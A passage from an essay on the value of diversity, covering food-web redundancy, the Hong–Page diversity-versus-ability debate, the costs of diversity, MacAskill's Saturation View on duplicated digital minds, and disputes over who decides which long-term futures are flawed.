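The ecologist Robert Ulanowicz studied a trade-off in food webs that averages can miss. In one of his examples, from the cypress swamps of Florida, large fish, turtles and snakes eat prawns, and alligators eat all three, so carbon passes from the prawns to the alligators. Suppose the fish pass on 10 per cent of the carbon they eat, and the turtles and snakes 5 per cent. If fish eat half the prawns and turtles and snakes eat the rest, the alligators get 7.5 of every 100 units of prawn carbon. If fish ate all the prawns, the alligators would get 10.

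A disease then kills the fish. With three routes, the alligators still get 2.5 units, and more once the turtles and snakes eat the prawns the fish would have eaten. With only the fish route, they get nothing. On these figures, the single route still provides more food on average unless the fish fail more than half the time. But several years without food would wipe out the alligators, so they couldn't benefit if the fish later recovered.

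In *Quantifying Sustainability* (2009), Ulanowicz and his colleagues tried to measure the balance between efficiency and diversity. They gave each food web a number, *a*, between 0 and 1. It is high when an ecologist who knows where energy is now can predict where it will go next, and it is 1 when every unit of energy has only one possible route. They scored the webs by −*a* × ln *a*, which is zero at both extremes and highest when *a* is about 0.37. The real ecosystems they examined mostly had middle values of *a*, and they took this as a sign that lasting systems need both efficient routes and spare ones.

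The swamp example makes that plausible, but the formula adds little support. Its peak comes from the equation they chose, and they adjusted it so that the peak matched the middle of their data. The value of *a* also depends on how many species an ecologist groups together. A government couldn't use the number to work out how many insulin suppliers its hospitals need.

Connections are distinct from diversity, and adding more can make a system either safer or more fragile. The ecologist C. S. Holling argued that mature ecosystems become so densely connected that a single disturbance, such as an insect outbreak, can sweep through them. Turner (2021), in *Is the Technosphere Underconnected?*, accepts that the world's industry could eventually reach that point, and sees a hint of it in the financial crisis of 2007–08. He thinks the greater problem today is missing connections, for example between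 the companies that make mobile phones and those that recycle them. A country with ten different power companies might be safer if it linked their grids, because when one company's plant failed, the others could supply its customers.

### Whether diversity beats ability

Some writers make a stronger claim, that a diverse group will solve problems better than a group of the most able people. This claim comes largely from a 2004 paper by Lu Hong and Scott Page, *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers*. In their computer simulation, each of 2,000 points on a circle has a random value, and problem solvers look for the highest. Each solver has three step lengths, such as 3, 7 and 11. It checks the points those distances ahead, one at a time, moves whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when none of its steps helps. The next member of the group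 then continues from that point.

Hong and Page found that groups of ten solvers chosen at random reached slightly higher points, on average, than groups made up of the ten who did best alone. The best solvers tended to use similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places. Hong and Page also proved a theorem that gives conditions under which the random group almost certainly does better.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson attacked the theorem. Her main complaint was that its assumptions nearly contain its conclusion. In an invented example, Ann is the ablest person in a pool and can solve eight problems out of ten. Ben can solve only five, but they include the two that Ann can't. If the pool is large enough, it contains many people with exactly Ann's methods, so the ten ablest people all use those methods and together still solve only eight problems.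 A large enough random group includes people with Ann's methods and people with Ben's, so it solves all ten. Thompson thought the theorem proved little more than this, and that the mathematics had given it an authority it didn't deserve.

Even the ten best cardiologists in a country know somewhat different things, and the case for a more diverse group depends on how much their knowledge overlaps. It also depends on whether ability carries over from one problem to the next. The values on Hong and Page's circle were random, so a solver who did well on one circle had no advantage on another. Patrick Grim, Daniel Singer and colleagues (2019) tested more structured problems, where skill did carry over, and found that groups of the best solvers often won. Someone choosing a team for heart surgery should want ability above all, while a committee looking for new ideas about heart disease has more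 reason to include people who think differently.

The dispute also affects arguments about the long-term future. In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp use Hong and Page's theorem to argue that gains from diversity outweigh gains from making each person more accurate. They conclude that a wide range of citizens would judge risks to humanity better than a few similar experts. They may be right, but the theorem is weak support for their conclusion.

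### When diversity does harm

Diversity usually costs money. Stirling points out that anyone who diversifies on purpose is spending money on options that look worse. Diversity also means duplicating experiments, paying the costs of dealing with more people, and losing economies of scale. If each country that supports CERN, the European physics laboratory, had spent its share on its own collider, none of the colliders would have been powerful enough to find the Higgs boson.

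Different standards can waste a lot of work too. At Gloucester in the 1840s, where Brunel's broad-gauge railway met a narrower one, porters had to move goods between trains by hand, and the town gained nothing from having a second gauge.

The worst problem with protecting variety is that it can protect cruelty. The United States had a greater variety of labour systems in 1860 than in 1870, because slavery was still one of them in 1860. Hardly anyone now would weigh that loss of diversity against the gains of abolition. The diversity index in Stirling's formula would fall when slavery ended, so the formula can deal with this case only if somebody gives slavery a very low performance score.

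People also appeal to diversity to promote things they want for other reasons. Stirling complains that advocates call a favourite technology "diverse", although only a whole system can be diverse. A new wind farm makes the power supply more diverse in a country that runs on coal, but less diverse in one that already gets most of its power from wind.

### Insurance, or good in itself

The reasons given so far for valuing diversity are that it gives a funder more chances of an outstanding result and lets people change course when they discover a mistake. If these were the only reasons, diversity would become less valuable as people learned more. Once the people in the valley knew for certain that one way of life was worth 100 and the other 40, they would have no reason to keep the worse one.

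MacAskill thinks something would still be missing from a world where everyone lived the same excellent life. He develops this idea, which comes from joint work with Christian Tarsney, in Forethought's draft paper *The Saturation View* (2026). The paper begins by arguing that most existing theories favour copies. If three different people have lives that score 90, 95 and 100 for wellbeing, raising the first two to 100 would make things better, since it helps them and harms nobody. On most theories, three different people at 100 are exactly as good as three copies of the best-off person. Those theories therefore imply that three copies are better than the original three people.

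This might matter in practice if digital minds become possible. A future civilisation could search for the mind that produces the most wellbeing per unit of energy, then run as many copies as physics allowed. Forethought calls this the Monoculture Problem. Such thorough optimisation would lead to a world with only one kind of life, even if it used a complete and accurate measure of each person's wellbeing.

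MacAskill's solution is to count each additional life for less when many similar lives already exist. In a toy version, lives of one kind with a total wellbeing of x add x / (1 + x/10,000) to the value of the world. The first life with a wellbeing of 100 adds 99, an exact copy adds 97, and the thousandth copy adds less than 1. Together, a thousand copies add about 9,100. If the same resources produced ten quite different kinds of life, with a hundred people of each kind at a wellbeing of 95, the total would be about 48,700.

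The thousandth person enjoys her life as much as the first, though, and may object to her life counting for less than a hundredth as much because of people she will never meet. The problem is worse for suffering, because if it worked the same way, torturing one more person would matter less when many others had already suffered the same torture. MacAskill accepts that the view has hard-to-accept implications in very bad worlds, and he has not settled how it should treat suffering.

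The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that nobody benefits from the variety, since moving from the world of copies to the varied world makes at least one life worse and none better. MacAskill, in *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, replied that most people would accept some less perfect moments for a richer life rather than relive their single best moment for ever, even if it could never bore them. He thinks we might view the lives of different people in the same way. *The Reified Referent*, a forum post, sides with Thornley and argues that a pattern that perhaps nobody ever experiences can't be valuable in itself.

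The comparison with a single life is weakest here, because nobody experiences all the lives in a galaxy the way a person experiences the whole of a varied life. MacAskill suggests that, morally speaking, we might all be living one life, though he admits this is a poetic way to put it. The theory will suit people who already feel that a universe of copies would be a loss, but it gives others little reason to share that feeling.

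People who value variety for its own sake can still end up without it. MacAskill imagines beings who each choose the best life available and all choose nearly the same one. Each might prefer a more varied world, but changing her own life would hardly make the world more varied. They have the same problem as the fish farmers with their filters, and would need to agree to live differently from one another.

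### Who decides that a future is flawed

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that even a world nearly everyone would call wonderful could miss most of the value that was possible. They use a scale on which extinction is worth 0 and a future about as good as humanity could realistically achieve is worth 1. A future is worth less than a half if a coin toss between the two would be better.

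One example is a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who are free to live almost as they like, in many different cultures, on an Earth with its nature restored. It could still go wrong if, say, its people owned conscious digital minds as property, banned something very valuable because it seemed unnatural, filled space with identical lives, or kept humanity small when it could have filled galaxies. They might never notice the mistake, because they would be content.

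The argument depends partly on treating a future's value as the product of several factors. Suppose there are five, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each scored between 0 and 1. A future that scores 0.9 on four of them and 0.1 on the fifth averages 0.74, but the product is only about 0.07. If each score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a future better than 75% of the alternatives has a value of only 0.034, while one better than 99.9% of them has a value of 0.48.

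If the factors were added instead, complete failure on one would reduce the total by at most a fifth. Multiplying is plausible for happiness, since a free and varied world of miserable people would be a disaster. It seems much less plausible for diversity, because a world of happy, free people who were all rather alike would still be worth a lot. A contribution to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* also warns against treating a future worth a small fraction of the best one as if it were barren. Our own world without its suffering might be worth only a tiny fraction of the best future, yet most people would be delighted to live there.

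Moorhouse and MacAskill do not claim to know which moral view is right, but averaging the possible views doesn't settle the matter. They compare two plans:

| | Best future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious plan | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Ambitious plan | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

To average several moral views, we have to put them on a common scale, and the choice of scale can change which plan looks better even when the probabilities stay the same. If we assume that all the views agree on how much better the best future is than extinction, the cautious plan wins easily. If we instead match the views in pairs, according to the kinds of good or harm on which they seem to agree, the ambitious plan looks far better. Moorhouse and MacAskill find the second method more plausible, but they say such comparisons are too difficult to support strong conclusions.

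Cremer and Kemp object to letting a small group of researchers make choices like this. They think numbers can make one group's moral preferences look objective. Researchers who define an existential catastrophe as the loss of most of the future's value have to decide what is valuable before they can identify the dangers, and those who have done so are not typical of humanity. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories in which an action's results determine whether it is right.

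In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that humanity make itself safe first and decide what it wants later, during a period he called the "Long Reflection". Cremer and Kemp answer that people can't tell whether they are safe until they know which futures to guard against. Even a policy of keeping options open requires a judgement about which options are worth keeping.

Cremer and Kemp want to separate the study of what could kill everyone, which most people agree would be bad, from debates about which societies are good. They want assemblies of ordinary citizens to deliberate about which risks are worth taking, partly because those citizens will have to bear them. They also expect citizens to restrain experts who get carried away. A diverse group, they think, would almost certainly refuse to sacrifice a billion living people for a minute improvement in the chance of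 a galactic utopia. This is a better argument for assemblies than the one from Hong and Page, because it only requires citizens to recognise an appalling proposal.

But citizens have accepted appalling things for centuries. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that most societies since farming began have practised slavery, subjugated women or punished people with great cruelty, and that often even the victims did not see this as wrong. Cremer and Kemp claim only that relying on one unpopular view is risky, not that a popular view must be true. Their assemblies would also include no one from the generations who would live longest with the results, but neither would any committee of philosophers.

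Suppose the valley's assembly votes by a large majority to merge Birch into Alder and end the festivals. Cremer and Kemp could say the residents had a right to decide, since they and their families would live with the outcome. Moorhouse and MacAskill could say the residents might have made a terrible mistake, even if it never made them unhappy. If the assembly instead left Birch alone for another thirty years, people in Alder could see the festivals for themselves, and their children could vote again.
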